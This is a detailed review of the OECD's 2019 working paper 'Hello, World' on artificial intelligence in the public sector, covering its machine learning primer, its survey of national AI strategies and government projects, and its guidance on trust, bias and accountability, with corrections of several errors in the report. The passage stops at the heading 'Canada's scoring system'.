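# "Hello, World: Artificial Intelligence and its Use in the Public Sector" (OECD, 2019)

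## Who made the report, and how it explains AI to civil servants

*Hello, World*, by Jamie Berryhill, Kévin Kok Heang and colleagues, is a 184-page introduction to artificial intelligence (AI) for civil servants. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body in Paris that compares its members' policies and drafts common standards, published it as a working paper in November 2019. It came from the Observatory of Public Sector Innovation (OPSI), a unit in the OECD's public governance directorate that collects examples of new practice in government and advises officials on trying them. The title refers to the first program that beginners in coding usually write, which prints "Hello, World" on the screen.

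Berryhill and Kok Heang worked at OPSI. Rob Clogher was studying for an executive master's degree in public administration at New York University and University College London, and Keegan McBride managed the GovAiLab at Tallinn University of Technology in Estonia. The report was OPSI's second introduction to a new technology, after *Blockchains Unchained* of June 2018. On 22 May 2019 the OECD Council had adopted a Recommendation on AI, which set out five principles for trustworthy AI and asked governments to take five kinds of action, including investing in research and preparing workers for change. The report was also meant to help officials act on those requests inside government.

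The research took ten months. OPSI put a draft online on 1 August 2019 and, in the OECD's *Call for Comments* (2019), invited corrections from anyone, including sceptics. It later extended the deadline to 15 September. Berryhill, Kok Heang and colleagues, in *Report Launch*, counted about 1,500 comments from over 75 people and organisations. The revisions included new sections on building diverse teams and on preparing for the changes that AI might bring later, neither of which was in the draft, the OECD's *Hello, World* (2019). The final text also adds deep learning to the draft's list of three main ways in which machines learn, which makes the list worse because deep learning does not belong with the others.

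### What counts as AI

Berryhill and colleagues note that experts do not agree on a definition of AI. They use the OECD's, which 42 national governments had accepted. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can, with varying degrees of autonomy, make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" in pursuit of objectives that people have set. The definition describes what a system does but not how, so it covers programs of hand-written rules as well as programs that learn and, read literally, even thermostats. That breadth suits an international agreement, but it is little help to an official who wants to know whether a product counts as AI. In November 2023 the OECD revised the definition so that people no longer have to define the objectives explicitly. It also added "content" to the list of outputs, which covers systems that generate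 text and pictures.

AI is hard to define partly because the meaning of the term shifts. Route-finding on a phone once counted as AI but is now seen as an ordinary feature. Playing chess also stopped counting after computers began to beat the best players. *Hello, World* calls this the AI effect. A participant in the consultation warned of the opposite problem, that "speed can masquerade as intelligence, but isn't".

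"Hello, World" distinguishes narrow AI, which does specific tasks such as recognising objects in pictures, translating text or turning speech into writing, from general AI, which would match or surpass human intelligence across domains. It says that all AI in 2019 was narrow and advises governments to concentrate on what AI could already do (the general-purpose models of the 2020s have since blurred the line). It pays particular attention to people and machines working together. In one example, a program generates dress designs, a person picks the best, and the program produces new designs from those choices until the person is satisfied. In such work, the design of the interface can matter as much as computing power, so an operator with one ordinary computer and good controls may outdo an operator with two supercomputers and bad controls.

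### Data before technique

The technical chapter starts with data, because AI has little to work on if a government's records are poor. Berryhill and colleagues use a pyramid from the data scientist Monica Rogati, in which an organisation first collects data, then stores them and lets them flow between offices, cleans them, combines and labels them, and only then applies AI. At the collection stage, officials have to find out whether the data exist, who holds them and why they were gathered, because data collected for one purpose may be poorly suited to another. Storage requires continuity, because a system may stop working if a ministry redesigns a form and changes a field the system relied on. "Hello, World" therefore advises agencies to keep a catalogue of their data and to know which systems depend on which data.

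"Hello, World" cites a survey in which data scientists spent up to 60% of their time cleaning data and only 20% analysing it. It illustrates cleaning with a table of iris flowers that Ronald Fisher published in 1936 and that machine learning students still practise on. The report's version of the table includes some typical faults: a blank cell, the word "Long" where a number belongs, a rose among the irises, and a petal 200 cm wide. In a set of 150 flowers, that petal alone would raise the average width by 1.3 cm, from about 3 cm to more than 4. But an odd value can also be the most interesting one, as when a bank looks for fraud among unusual transactions, so someone has to find out where it came from before deleting it.

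Labelling means marking what the system is to predict. In the iris table, the label is the species. The four measurements are features, the information the system uses to predict the species.

The table also has an unintentional error. Fisher's columns give sepal length, sepal width, petal length and petal width, in that order. The report keeps the numbers in that order but puts the petal headings first. Its first flower, an *Iris setosa*, is therefore listed with petals 5.1 cm long and sepals 1.4 cm long, the reverse of the real measurements. The OECD draft has the same headings, so the error remained after the consultation.

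### Rules and learning

Rules-based AI is the older way to make a computer behave intelligently. People write rules of the form IF this condition holds, THEN take that action, and the computer follows them. Telephone menus work like this. Anyone can read the rules, and an official can tell a citizen exactly which one led to a refusal. But experts have to put what they know into words, programmers have to turn it into code, and someone has to revise the code by hand whenever the procedure changes. As the rules multiply, new ones begin to contradict old ones.

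In machine learning, people instead supply examples, or a way of scoring attempts, and the computer derives its own rules. Berryhill and colleagues illustrate the difference with chess. A rules-based program contains the whole game as IF-THEN statements, such as "IF piece is pawn THEN it can only move one position forward", plus rules for the best move in situations that the programmers foresaw. A learning program infers how to play from the moves and results of many past games.

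The pawn rule is wrong, because a pawn may advance two squares from its starting position and captures diagonally. Exceptions like these make rules-based systems laborious to write, so the error supports the report's point. The example is misleading in other ways. The rules of chess are few and public, and programmers normally give them to a learning program too, which then has to learn which legal moves are good. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, won mainly by searching through millions of possible continuations, which fits neither the rules-based nor the learning description. Benefit claims would have been a better example for civil servants. The law already states who is eligible, so programmers can write rules that follow it. But nobody can write down in advance what every fraudulent claim looks like, so a system that learns from past cases may help detect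 them.

Governments can use both. "Hello, World" suggests starting with robotic process automation, software that repeats routine clerical steps according to fixed rules, partly because it solves simple problems cheaply and partly because it generates data that a later system can learn from.

### From training to use

A transport office might want to predict from the weather whether people will drive or take public transport. Its records show the outlook, the temperature, the wind and how each traveller made the trip. One record shows a traveller driving on a sunny, cold and windy day, and another shows a traveller taking public transport on a sunny, hot and calm day. The office splits the records at random, usually 80% for training and 20% for testing. During training, a statistical procedure adjusts the model until its predictions fit the training records. The office then runs the model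 on the test records, which played no part in training, and compares the predictions with what people did. If the results are good enough, the office starts running the model on each day's forecast and adjusts the supply of buses and trains accordingly.

The test is meant to catch overfitting, which happens when a model fits its training data too closely. The data might include someone who took the bus in a storm only because their car was at the garage. An overfitted model treats that one-off as a pattern, so it scores well in training but fails on new cases. Underfitting is the opposite problem, when the model is too simple to capture the pattern.

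Berryhill and colleagues are unreliable on the order of the last steps. In their account, the office tests the model first and then looks for improvements on a further "validation" set. Practitioners use validation data first, to choose between versions of a model, and keep the test data for a final check. An office that goes on adjusting its model after the test no longer knows how well the model will do on new cases. Berryhill and colleagues are also careless with their example data. Traveller number 200 takes the car on a mild, rainy day without wind in one table, and public transport in the same weather in the next.

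A test also can't reveal a fault that runs through all the data. A model trained on the report's iris table would do well on the fifth held back for testing, because the same wrong headings apply there. Its errors would start when a botanist measured a fresh flower and entered its petal length under "petal length". "Hello, World" also warns that the world can change after a model is deployed. A few months after the report was published, the Covid-19 pandemic emptied buses and trains, and five years of weather and travel records became a poor guide to who would board.

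The travel model uses supervised learning, in which every example comes with the right answer. The task is called classification when the answer is a category, as it is here or when a bank sorts loan applicants by risk, and regression when the answer is a number, such as the price of a house. Fire and emergency services in Queensland, Australia, used regression to estimate the daily probability of floods, fires and road crashes.

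Unsupervised learning looks for structure in data that has not been labelled with answers, for instance by grouping similar customers or finding products that people tend to buy together. It does not name the groups, and an official has to judge whether they mean anything.

In reinforcement learning, the system generates its own data by trial and error. A simulated car tries different combinations of speed and braking, and gets a reward when it drives further and a penalty when it crashes. The Japanese manufacturer Fanuc has robots that learn to pick up objects this way in about eight hours. The results depend heavily on how people set the reward, since a car rewarded only for never hitting anything could earn a perfect score by staying parked. Chess programs can learn from the recorded moves of human players, which is supervised learning, or from games against themselves, which is reinforcement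 learning. Self-play has produced strategies that people had not thought of.

Deep learning, which Berryhill and colleagues list beside supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning, is a family of models called artificial neural networks, which have several layers. The other three terms describe whether a system learns from answers, unlabelled data or rewards, and a deep learning network can learn from any of these. Each node in the network holds a number. To compute it, the program multiplies each number in the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through an "activation function". Training changes the weights and normally leaves the activation functions fixed, although the report describes training as changing the activation functions. If the first layer holds the colours of the pixels in a photograph, the last can give the answer "cat" or "dog", and a network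 that learns this from labelled photographs is doing supervised learning.

Some examples in "Hello, World" fit more than one category on its list. It cites a 2018 study of tax evasion that combined deep learning with reinforcement learning, and it devotes a box to GPT-2, a text generator that learned from unlabelled web pages by predicting the next word. This overlap matters when a ministry is buying a system, because it can't tell from a supplier's offer of "deep learning" whether officials must first label thousands of old case files by hand. The term does suggest that the system will need a lot of data and computing power, and that its results will be hard to explain.

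### Counting the errors

A confusion matrix is the standard way to record the performance of a system that gives yes-or-no answers. It is a table that compares the system's predictions with what turned out to be true. Someone must first decide which answer counts as "positive". A true positive is then a case the system rightly flagged, and a false positive is one it wrongly flagged. A true negative is a case it rightly cleared, and a false negative is one it missed.

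Berryhill and colleagues print the table correctly but explain it wrongly. They return to the travellers without saying whether the car or public transport is the positive answer. Their false positive is someone the model predicted would not take the car but who does, and their false negative is someone it predicted would take public transport but who does not. With only two ways to travel, these are the same event. They never describe the opposite mistake, in which the model predicts the car for someone who takes public transport.

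The next slip is more serious. In a medical example, "Hello, World" says that whether a prediction is good or bad matters less when the patient is healthy, and it calls such cases "false negative or true negative". But a false negative is a sick patient whom the test has missed, the error the report has just warned about. The first term should be "false positive". Both passages also appear in the OECD draft.

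In an invented example of how the table should work, a customs service screens 100,000 parcels, of which 100 are dangerous. Its system catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 (true positives) | 4,995 (false positives) | 5,085 |
| Cleared | 10 (false negatives) | 94,905 (true negatives) | 94,915 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

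Accuracy, which *Hello, World* calls the most common measure, is the share of all parcels that the system classified correctly. That is 90 plus 94,905 out of 100,000, or about 95%. Sensitivity, which the report also mentions, is the share of dangerous parcels that the system caught, 90%. Neither measure shows inspectors how likely a flagged parcel is to be dangerous. Precision does, but the chapter leaves it out. It is the share of flagged parcels that are dangerous, here 90 out of 5,085, or 1.8%. More than 98% of alarms are false because harmless parcels outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces thousands of alarms. If 10,000 of the parcels were dangerous, the same system would flag 9,000 of those and 4,500 harmless ones, and two alarms in three would be real.

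A less useful system can even have higher accuracy. A system that flags nothing is right about 99,900 of the 100,000 parcels, which makes it 99.9% accurate, but it never finds a dangerous one. The system with 95% accuracy is much more useful. Inspectors who open the 5,085 parcels it flags find 90 dangerous ones, while opening the same number at random would turn up about five. The travel model's 80% accuracy may also say little about its usefulness. If eight people in ten drive whatever the weather, a model that predicts "car" every time is just as accurate.

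An official should do these sums before signing a contract. Even if a supplier's claim of 95% accuracy is true, the customs service will still have to find staff to open some 5,000 parcels and decide what they may do based on an alarm that is nearly always false. With parcels, false alarms mostly waste time. When a tax office or a benefits agency screens people, each false positive puts an innocent person under suspicion, so the report's remark about healthy patients would be risky advice in much of government even if it used the right term.

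"Hello, World" is more convincing when it adds that technical staff alone cannot choose between measures, because the choice has to reflect the interests and values of citizens. Operators can adjust how sensitive most systems are. If the customs service chose a more sensitive setting that caught 99 of the 100 dangerous parcels but wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless ones, its inspectors would find nine more dangerous parcels and have to open 14,985 more harmless ones.

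## The survey of national AI strategies and government projects

Chapter 3 of *Hello, World* turns from the technology to what governments were doing with it in 2019. It counts national AI strategies and describes a range of government AI projects. The strategies and the projects need separate checks because a government can have either one without the other.

### Fifty strategies, some of them unwritten

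OPSI looked for national AI strategies, or similar guiding policies, that governments had published or announced by 15 November 2019. It found 50, counting the European Union as one country, and checked whether each covered the government's own use of AI. Thirty-six countries had, or planned, either a separate strategy for the public sector or a dedicated focus on it within a wider strategy. Four more discussed government mainly as a supporter of the wider economy. That leaves ten, and OPSI could not tell whether several of the forthcoming strategies would cover government use, largely because governments had said little in public about their contents.

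The totals therefore mix finished documents with promised ones. OPSI relied on public statements about the expected contents of promised strategies. The executive summary states that the 36 "have (or plan to have)" a public-sector element. Chapter 3 omits the words in brackets and puts the qualification in a footnote, so a reader who starts there may think that all 36 already existed.

The number of national AI strategies depends heavily on what counts as one. In December 2018 a factsheet by the European Commission (2018) listed five EU countries with targeted AI strategies, four with AI measures inside a digital strategy, and 13 that were still developing policies. Counting only targeted strategies gives five countries, while counting everything gives 20, since Denmark and Germany each appeared in two lists. A later study, *Missing Persons*, examined 68 countries and the EU and found that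 about 43 of them had a strategy by October 2022, fewer than OPSI had counted three years earlier. The study may have missed strategies outside its sample, but the lower figure could also mean that OPSI's total included plans that governments had not finished.

The count also measures only intentions. A strategy with a budget and a responsible minister counts the same as one without either, and OPSI did not measure whether any strategy had changed what officials do. When Berryhill and colleagues launched the report, they called the 36 a "positive and encouraging sign" that governments recognised both the potential and the challenges of AI in their own work. That reading is fair, since they claimed only that governments were interested. They also point out that, with 50 strategies counted, most countries were not yet planning one.

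### What the strategies contained

Nearly all the strategies aimed to promote economic growth by funding research. Most also promised ethical and secure AI and more training for specialists. The parts about government tended to propose experiments, automation of routine work, better management of public data, guidance on ethics, and training for civil servants.

Italy is the report's main example. In March 2018, a task force led by the Agency for Digital Italy published a white paper called *Artificial Intelligence at the Service of Citizens*. It recommended a national platform where developers could find good data, code and models and test systems before release. It also proposed publishing the results of algorithms so that others could reproduce them, creating a national centre to support AI in the public sector, and providing open resources in Italian, which matter for any system that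 processes letters written in Italian. The report presents the white paper as Italy's public-sector strategy, but it consists of recommendations to the government, and nine months later the European Commission still listed Italy among the countries developing their policies.

The chapter contains a serious misprint about EU funding. Berryhill and colleagues write that the EU had called on the public and private sectors to increase their investment in AI by at least EUR 20 million by the end of 2020, and had allocated an initial EUR 1.5 billion in research funding. Both figures can't be right, because the initial funding would be 75 times the target. The European Commission's April 2018 press announcement, *Artificial intelligence*, gives the target as at least EUR 20 billion, a thousand times the report's figure. The Commission repeated the EUR 20 billion target in December in *Member States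 and Commission to work together to boost artificial intelligence*. An official who used the report's figure in a briefing would have greatly understated Europe's ambition, since EUR 20 million is less than 1% of what private investors in Europe had already spent on AI in 2016, which the Commission's factsheet estimated at EUR 2.4 to 3.2 billion.

Three pages later, Berryhill and colleagues make a smaller mistake. They write that the EU had "pledged" EUR 2.5 billion for public-private partnerships, but the Commission had only said it expected its own EUR 1.5 billion to trigger another EUR 2.5 billion from existing partnerships.

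### Where the project results come from

About 30 of the more than 300 entries on OPSI's online Case Study Platform involved AI in 2019, and several of the report's examples come from there. Any public-sector innovator can submit a project, which makes it easy to learn what governments are trying, but teams have little reason to submit projects that failed. Other examples come from trade press, consultancies and the companies that built the systems. Few include a comparison with what would have happened without AI. One exception is a test by Google and Northwestern Medicine, a medical centre in Chicago, in which a system predicted lung cancer from scans at least as accurately as experienced radiologists. No government ran that test.

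**Coding injury reports in the United States.** The Bureau of Labor Statistics collects hundreds of thousands of reports of workplace injuries and illnesses each year. Employers describe what happened in ordinary words, which someone has to turn into codes before the cases can be counted. If a nurse strains their lower back while catching a patient, the record needs codes for the occupation, the type of injury, the part of the body, the event and its source. Berryhill and colleagues put this work at 25,000 staff hours a year. They write that the bureau began using AI for the easiest cases in 2014 and had since extended it to half of all surveys. They also write that AI coded more accurately than a trained employee and could do a month of that employee's coding in a day. Their account comes from a 2018 publication by the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit, and a research centre that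 belongs to IBM, which sells AI.

The "half" is slightly wrong and was already out of date. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Deep neural networks*, the bureau expected to assign nearly half of all *codes* automatically for 2016. A single report can get its occupation code from the program and its event code from a person, so this doesn't mean that half the reports needed no human work. By May 2019, six months before *Hello, World* came out, the bureau had automated 85% of the work, according to Nextgov's *How the Bureau of Labor Statistics is Ditching Hand-coding Data* (2019). Figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics give the share of each main code that the program assigned:

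| Survey year | Occupation | Type of injury | Part of body | Source | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2016 | 75% | 70% | 68% | 25% | 14% |
| 2018 | 86% | 94% | 93% | 74% | 59% |
| 2019 | 90% | 94% | 91% | 71% | 73% |
| 2020 | 65% | 73% | 70% | 50% | 66% |

The event was one of the last codes that the Bureau of Labor Statistics handed over to the program. The bureau's slides illustrate one difficulty with the example of a man falling on a car and a car falling on a man, which are different accidents described in the same words. The program also had to recognize that "lansaper" means "landscaper". The bureau began with logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical method, and at first used it only to review codes that people had assigned. It moved to a neural network in 2018 and to a transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, in 2021.

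This is the best-supported success in the chapter. A person and a program can easily be compared fairly because both can code the same report, and the bureau published its progress each year. Mistakes are also fairly harmless, since a miscoded sprain slightly distorts a statistic but does not deprive anyone of a benefit.

The environment department of Queensland, Australia, trained a system to recognise farmland, housing and other land uses in satellite images. Berryhill and colleagues report that it was 97% accurate and could map the whole state in six weeks, where manual methods took years. The time saving is large and plausible, but the accuracy is harder to interpret without figures for each type of land. If 90% of the state were pasture, for example, a system could be 97% accurate overall and still mislabel 30% of everything else. That would matter to officials who wanted to know which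 crops a cyclone had hit, one of the uses the report suggests.

**Answering questions in Latvia and Portugal.** The Latvian Register of Enterprises launched the chatbot UNA in June 2018 to answer common questions from businesses and tell them how their registration was going. UNA had answered over 22,000 questions from almost 4,000 users. These figures show that people tried it, but not whether its answers were right, or whether someone who asked five questions was satisfied or kept rephrasing the first. Berryhill and colleagues also don't report whether the register received fewer calls. Portugal's chatbot Sigma, launched in February 2019 on the government's ePortugal website, had registered over 46,250 interactions by July, a figure with the same weakness. Sigma was at least designed to offer users the option of speaking to a person when it detected that its answer was inadequate.

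The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports that Portugal continued the idea with a virtual assistant on the same website, trained on more than 2,000 standardised descriptions of public services. It also reports that Iceland's chatbot, Askur, handles 90% of citizens' correspondence and has greatly reduced calls and emails to service centres. A fall in calls is a better measure than a count of questions, though some people may stop calling because they have given up.

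### Three case studies from the annex

*Hello, World* ends with longer case studies, which explain more about how the systems worked but have no stronger evidence of results.

Transport Canada, the federal transport department, receives nearly a million records a year about air cargo before it is loaded. A record can have from 10 to 100 fields, such as the sender's address and the weight. An employee who checked one record a minute would get through less than a tenth of them. In 2018, the department tried two ways of finding risky parcels in its "bomb-in-a-box" pilot. One system learned from records that staff had already assessed for risk, and the other looked for unusual shipments without using those assessments. The team also found that software could read the free-text descriptions and sort cargo into meaningful categories in real time.

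The department, which wrote the original account of the project, said that AI could increase safety and security "15-fold" because software could check every record, while staff could check only a small subset. That figure estimates the increase in records checked, and checking 15 times as many does not make flights 15 times as safe. The pilot's risk indicators were described as "accurate", but the first system learned from staff judgements, so a high accuracy score may only mean that it agrees with staff, including where they were wrong. Real bombs are too rare to provide much of a test. The department planned to compare the new method with the old one before using it, and hoped to have a finished system as early as March 2021.

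CitizenLab's platform groups citizens' ideas for their government by topic, so that officials don't have to read thousands of comments one by one. During the Belgian climate protests of early 2019, it collected 1,700 ideas, 2,600 comments and 32,000 votes over three months. CitizenLab used the resulting groups to draft a report with 16 recommendations for politicians. Contributions arrived in French, Dutch and English, and the team got the best results by translating everything into one language first. In the town of Temse, officials mapped residents' ideas about transport to see which areas had the most problems.

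Berryhill and colleagues add that the process helps to build trust and has made citizens more willing to take part, but they give no survey or participation figures to support this. Chapter 3 calls CitizenLab a civil society organisation, but the annex correctly calls it a company. The difference matters because CitizenLab was selling the platform whose benefits it described. They also report no test of the grouping. An official would want to know how often the software put an idea in the wrong group, and whether unusual ideas were overlooked because it put them in large groups.

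Finland's AuroraAI was far more ambitious, and in 2019 it was still largely a plan. It was meant to link public and private services around events in people's lives, so that someone going through a divorce, for example, would not have to find out which offices to contact. Citizens would create a digital profile called DigiMe and decide who could use the data in it. The network would compare anonymised profiles, suggest services that had helped people in similar situations, and adjust its suggestions based on feedback. The first pilots dealt with moving away to study, staying in work through lifelong learning, and family wellbeing after a divorce.

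In April 2019 the programme's planners asked for EUR 100 million over four years to launch 10 to 20 services. The new government promised to continue the work only "as permitted by the overall spending limits". Berryhill and colleagues report no results from the pilots and refer readers to the programme's own plan. The case is a useful account of how a government might organise services around people's needs, but it offers no evidence that AI could do this.

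### Predicting which children are at risk

The Behavioural Insights Team, which began as a unit of the UK government, built a system to help social workers recognise children who needed specialised care. It combined details about the child with the referral and the social workers' case notes, and sorted children into risk categories. Berryhill and colleagues mention it in chapter 2 as an example of supervised learning, together with a visa system in Hong Kong, and write that both could reduce workloads, improve accuracy and make decisions more consistent.

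A larger test followed in September 2020. What Works for Children's Social Care, a British research organisation, spent 18 months building models with four English councils, using three to seven years of records from each. The models were designed to predict eight outcomes, such as whether a child would need a protection plan within six to 12 months of first contact. The researchers built four versions for each outcome to see whether adding the text of social workers' reports helped, and how well a model did when it had only past data, as it would in real use.

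On average, the models missed four out of five children at risk, and six out of ten children they flagged were not at risk, according to Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds*. If 100 children in a council's records were at risk, such a model would flag 20 of them, miss the other 80, and wrongly flag 30 children who were not at risk. None of the models met the researchers' preset threshold that at least 65% of flagged children be at risk, a level the researchers considered too low for real use.

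Adding the text of reports improved some models and made others worse. This surprised Michael Sanders, who co-wrote the study. He had worked on the subject at the Behavioural Insights Team, where text had helped a good deal with data from a single borough. Sanders thought the language of case notes was likely to change as staff left and working methods evolved, so a model trained on old notes would do worse on new ones.

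The study did not test the Behavioural Insights Team's system itself, and Jenny Coles, president of the Association of Directors of Children's Services, pointed out that it did not settle whether such models could ever work. But the researchers were reporting the failure of models they had built themselves, which makes the result more credible than a success reported by a supplier. In late 2019, around the time *Hello, World* was published, the London borough of Hackney dropped a commercial system for identifying families who needed early help, because the system had not "realise[d] the expected benefits".

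Social workers were unenthusiastic too. Of 129 who answered a poll for the study, 34% thought that nobody should use such tools. Only 26% supported the most popular use, finding families who might benefit from early help.

This was a much harder task than assigning injury codes in the United States, where the description of an accident already contains most of what a coder needs to know. A child's file can't show what will happen next, which depends partly on what social workers decide to do.

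### How the OECD counts now

The OECD has since moved from reading strategies to surveying governments. Its 2026 figures cover 36 member countries, and the match with the 36 public-sector strategies of 2019 is a coincidence. Germany and the United States did not take part, and most of the answers describe 2023 and 2024. Of the 36 countries, 33 had a strategy for AI in government, and Canada, Mexico and Switzerland did not. The lack of a strategy is weak evidence of what else a government had done, since Mexico also had no dedicated funding stream for AI in government, but Canada already had binding rules on automated decisions. Canada and Switzerland have since published strategies.

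Use of AI is slightly more common than strategies for it. The OECD found it in 35 of the 36 countries, but a country qualified by using AI in just one of four areas of government work:

| Area of work | 2023 survey | 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Internal processes | 23 of 33 countries (70%) | 31 of 36 (86%) |
| Public services | 22 of 33 (67%) | 27 of 36 (75%) |
| Policymaking | 11 of 33 (33%) | 13 of 36 (36%) |
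| Oversight and accountability | not measured | 12 of 36 (33%) |

Counting individual systems is harder. The Dutch government's public register lists over 1,300 algorithms, and the British one has 131 records. The difference probably reflects what each government registers more than how much AI it uses. Only six of the 36 countries have an open register. The OECD's online database, *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* (2025), tracks AI policies from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. *Introducing GAIIN* reported that it held over 1,300 initiatives. That figure isn't comparable with OPSI's 50 because it counts individual policies, and one country may have dozens.

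The OECD also collected 200 examples of government AI across 11 areas of work for its September 2025 report, *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*. Of these, 57% were meant to automate, streamline or tailor processes and services. The OECD found that many projects were still pilots because governments struggled to expand them.

Evidence of results remains scarce. Only ten of the 36 countries in the 2026 figures had studied the financial or other effects of any government AI project, even in advance. Yet half of the 36 said they based decisions to adopt AI on evidence of possible savings or greater efficiency.

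## The guidance on using AI well: fit, trust, bias, transparency and accountability

Chapter 4 of *Hello, World* contains its advice, from choosing a problem to writing a national strategy. Berryhill and colleagues see great potential for AI in government but caution that it "may not be the optimal solution for many or even most problems".

### Is AI the right tool?

The chapter advises officials to start with the people who will use a service, find out what gets in their way, and only then compare AI with simpler remedies. Officials often start with a technology instead and then look for a use for it. The best remedy is often an existing technology, or a way to make old systems exchange data. The chapter borrows a checklist from the United States Digital Service that includes spending time with users early on, testing prototypes on real people and writing down the lessons.

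The British start-up Accurx set out to use machine learning to improve how doctors prescribe antibiotics. It found a more effective business in sending text messages that got more patients to turn up for appointments. The story is a good argument for talking to users, but the messages solved a different problem, and "Hello, World" gives no evidence that antibiotic prescribing improved as a result.

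AI is likely to predict better than people when the outcome depends on many interacting indicators, there are plenty of stable and representative data, and the cases are routine. Coding injury reports meets all three conditions. Finding a bomb using air cargo records does not meet the last one, and neither does predicting many of the disasters that governments would most like to foresee. The state government of New South Wales, Australia, asks its agencies whether their plan would be unworkable without AI, a stricter test that few chatbots would pass.

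The chapter leaves open who should look for problems suited to AI. Staff who run a service know its problems, but different teams may duplicate each other's work. A central team can set priorities, but it may push AI on managers who don't need it. One compromise is a central fund to which teams apply for money. Portugal set aside EUR 10 million over three years for such a fund and had approved 44 projects by August 2019.

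### Room to experiment

Berryhill and colleagues admit that letting officials experiment freely may undermine the consistent safeguards that the rest of the chapter asks for. They also warn that waiting for perfect rules slows learning, and that careless practices can become normal while nobody is openly testing better ones. Their answer is the sandbox, a supervised space in which a government relaxes some rules for a limited time and number of participants, or keeps sensitive data apart from its other networks.

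The chapter's three examples of sandboxes were all still plans in 2019. Estonia wanted to give projects flexible funding and temporary use of powerful computers. Finland wanted to test services on data that citizens had agreed to share. Lithuania wanted developers to try out products "in a live environment". A sandbox that uses old records can harm few people, but a live test may process real claims from applicants who had not agreed to take part. The chapter doesn't say what protection they should have. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, from June 2025, tests on sample data are exempt from Canada's rules on automated decisions, but a pilot has to follow them once its outputs contribute to decisions about real clients.

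### Earning trust

People who distrust their government are less likely to support its use of AI, so much of the chapter is about earning trust. Berryhill and colleagues advise officials to set up legal, ethical and technical frameworks at the design stage, because faults cost more to fix later, and then to monitor whether systems comply. They rightly say that principles have to be "actionable", but most of those they list are not. One box lists five principles, including beneficence and justice, and another lists four values from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI: respect, connect, care and protect. It is hard to see how officials could determine that a system had failed to "connect".

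A more useful item, from a list of factors behind socially beneficial AI, is to write requirements that a trial could show a system fails to meet, and to test them in small steps, first in the laboratory and then outside it. For example, a benefits office could commit in advance to dropping any system that wrongly flags more than 2% of honest claimants.

The chapter also tells officials to keep consulting the people a system affects, and points them to printable cards and field guides on design methods. These help a team understand the users of a website, but are less useful for understanding someone whom a fraud model has wrongly flagged and who may not know the model exists.

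The advice on the role of humans is more specific. Officials who work beside a system should know which part of the decision is theirs, how much authority they have, and enough about the system's weaknesses to notice when it goes wrong. The diagram meant to help them think about this comes from work on armed conflict. Berryhill and colleagues warn that human review is expensive at scale and does not remove all risk, but they omit one important reason: a busy official may simply accept the system's output. A department that wants to count human review as a safeguard should record how often its staff overrule the system, and how often they are right to. The chapter also makes the fair point that officials without AI make mistakes and have biases too, so delaying its use also harms citizens.

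Explaining a decision is hard when a model relies on correlations that no theory explains. In 2019, lawyers disagreed about whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation. The chapter advises governments to try to explain decisions anyway. They can choose a model that people can interpret, which involves a trade-off, or use special tools to examine a complex one. Google's TCAV, for example, estimates how much a concept such as stripes contributes to a neural network's conclusion that a picture shows a zebra. Such a tool may reveal that a network relies on something it shouldn't, but it would not give a citizen a usable reason for a refusal.

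Chapter 2 is stricter and less consistent. It says that public bodies must fully understand decisions based on AI and be able to explain them, but also that explanations matter less where results are more important, as in diagnosing a disease. These two rules conflict when a public hospital uses AI to diagnose a patient.

The most usable advice on accountability comes from Etalab, the French government's open data task force. Etalab says an agency should tell people when it uses an algorithm, explain how the algorithm works in general, explain individual results, justify its choice of algorithm, publish the source code, and let people appeal. Citizens and journalists can check whether an agency has done each of these.

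### Where bias comes from

Chapter 2 distinguishes several kinds of bias. Statistical bias is a consistent error in a model's predictions, as when a program overprices every house by EUR 1,000. Sampling bias comes from collecting data on only part of the population. In 2009, 96% of participants in genome-wide studies, which look for links between genes and traits such as disease, had European ancestry, and in 2016 the figure was still 81%. Even complete and correct data can reflect past discrimination, for instance in whom employers hired. A developer can fix the pricing error by subtracting EUR 1,000 from each prediction, and researchers can recruit more participants, but adding more records of unfair hiring only reinforces the pattern.

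The main example is *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which tested how accurately commercial systems classified faces as male or female. The systems were wrong about up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Berryhill and colleagues write that the study showed facial recognition systems recognised women of colour less accurately than white men, but recognition is a different task. Their advice to look at combinations of characteristics is sound, because an agency that checked results for women and for darker-skinned people separately would have understated the problem.

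Chapter 4 gives the example of software that some American judges use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In Broward County, Florida, the software often overestimated the risk for black defendants and underestimated it for white ones. Berryhill and colleagues conclude that governments must monitor outcomes for discrimination by ethnicity, gender, income, disability and age. But they don't mention that a system can be fair by one measure and unfair by another.

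Suppose that 50 of 100 people in one group reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. A program flags 50 people in the first group, 40 of them correctly, and 20 in the second, 16 of them correctly. In both groups, it flags 80% of reoffenders, and 80% of its flags are correct. But it wrongly flags 20% of the people who do not reoffend in the first group (10 of 50), compared with 5% in the second (4 of 80). As long as the groups reoffend at different rates, no adjustment can make all three percentages equal across the groups unless the program never flags anyone wrongly. Even with monitoring, someone has to decide which kind of equality matters most.

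The chapter's remedies for bias are better data, adjustments, removing the variables that cause it, diverse teams and peer review. Removing a variable such as sex can leave other clues to it in the data. Amazon's experimental recruiting program, which the chapter also describes, marked down CVs that contained the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges, and it could have done so without data on each applicant's sex. A diverse team still has to test for bias, though it may think of more groups to test.

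### Canada's scoring system

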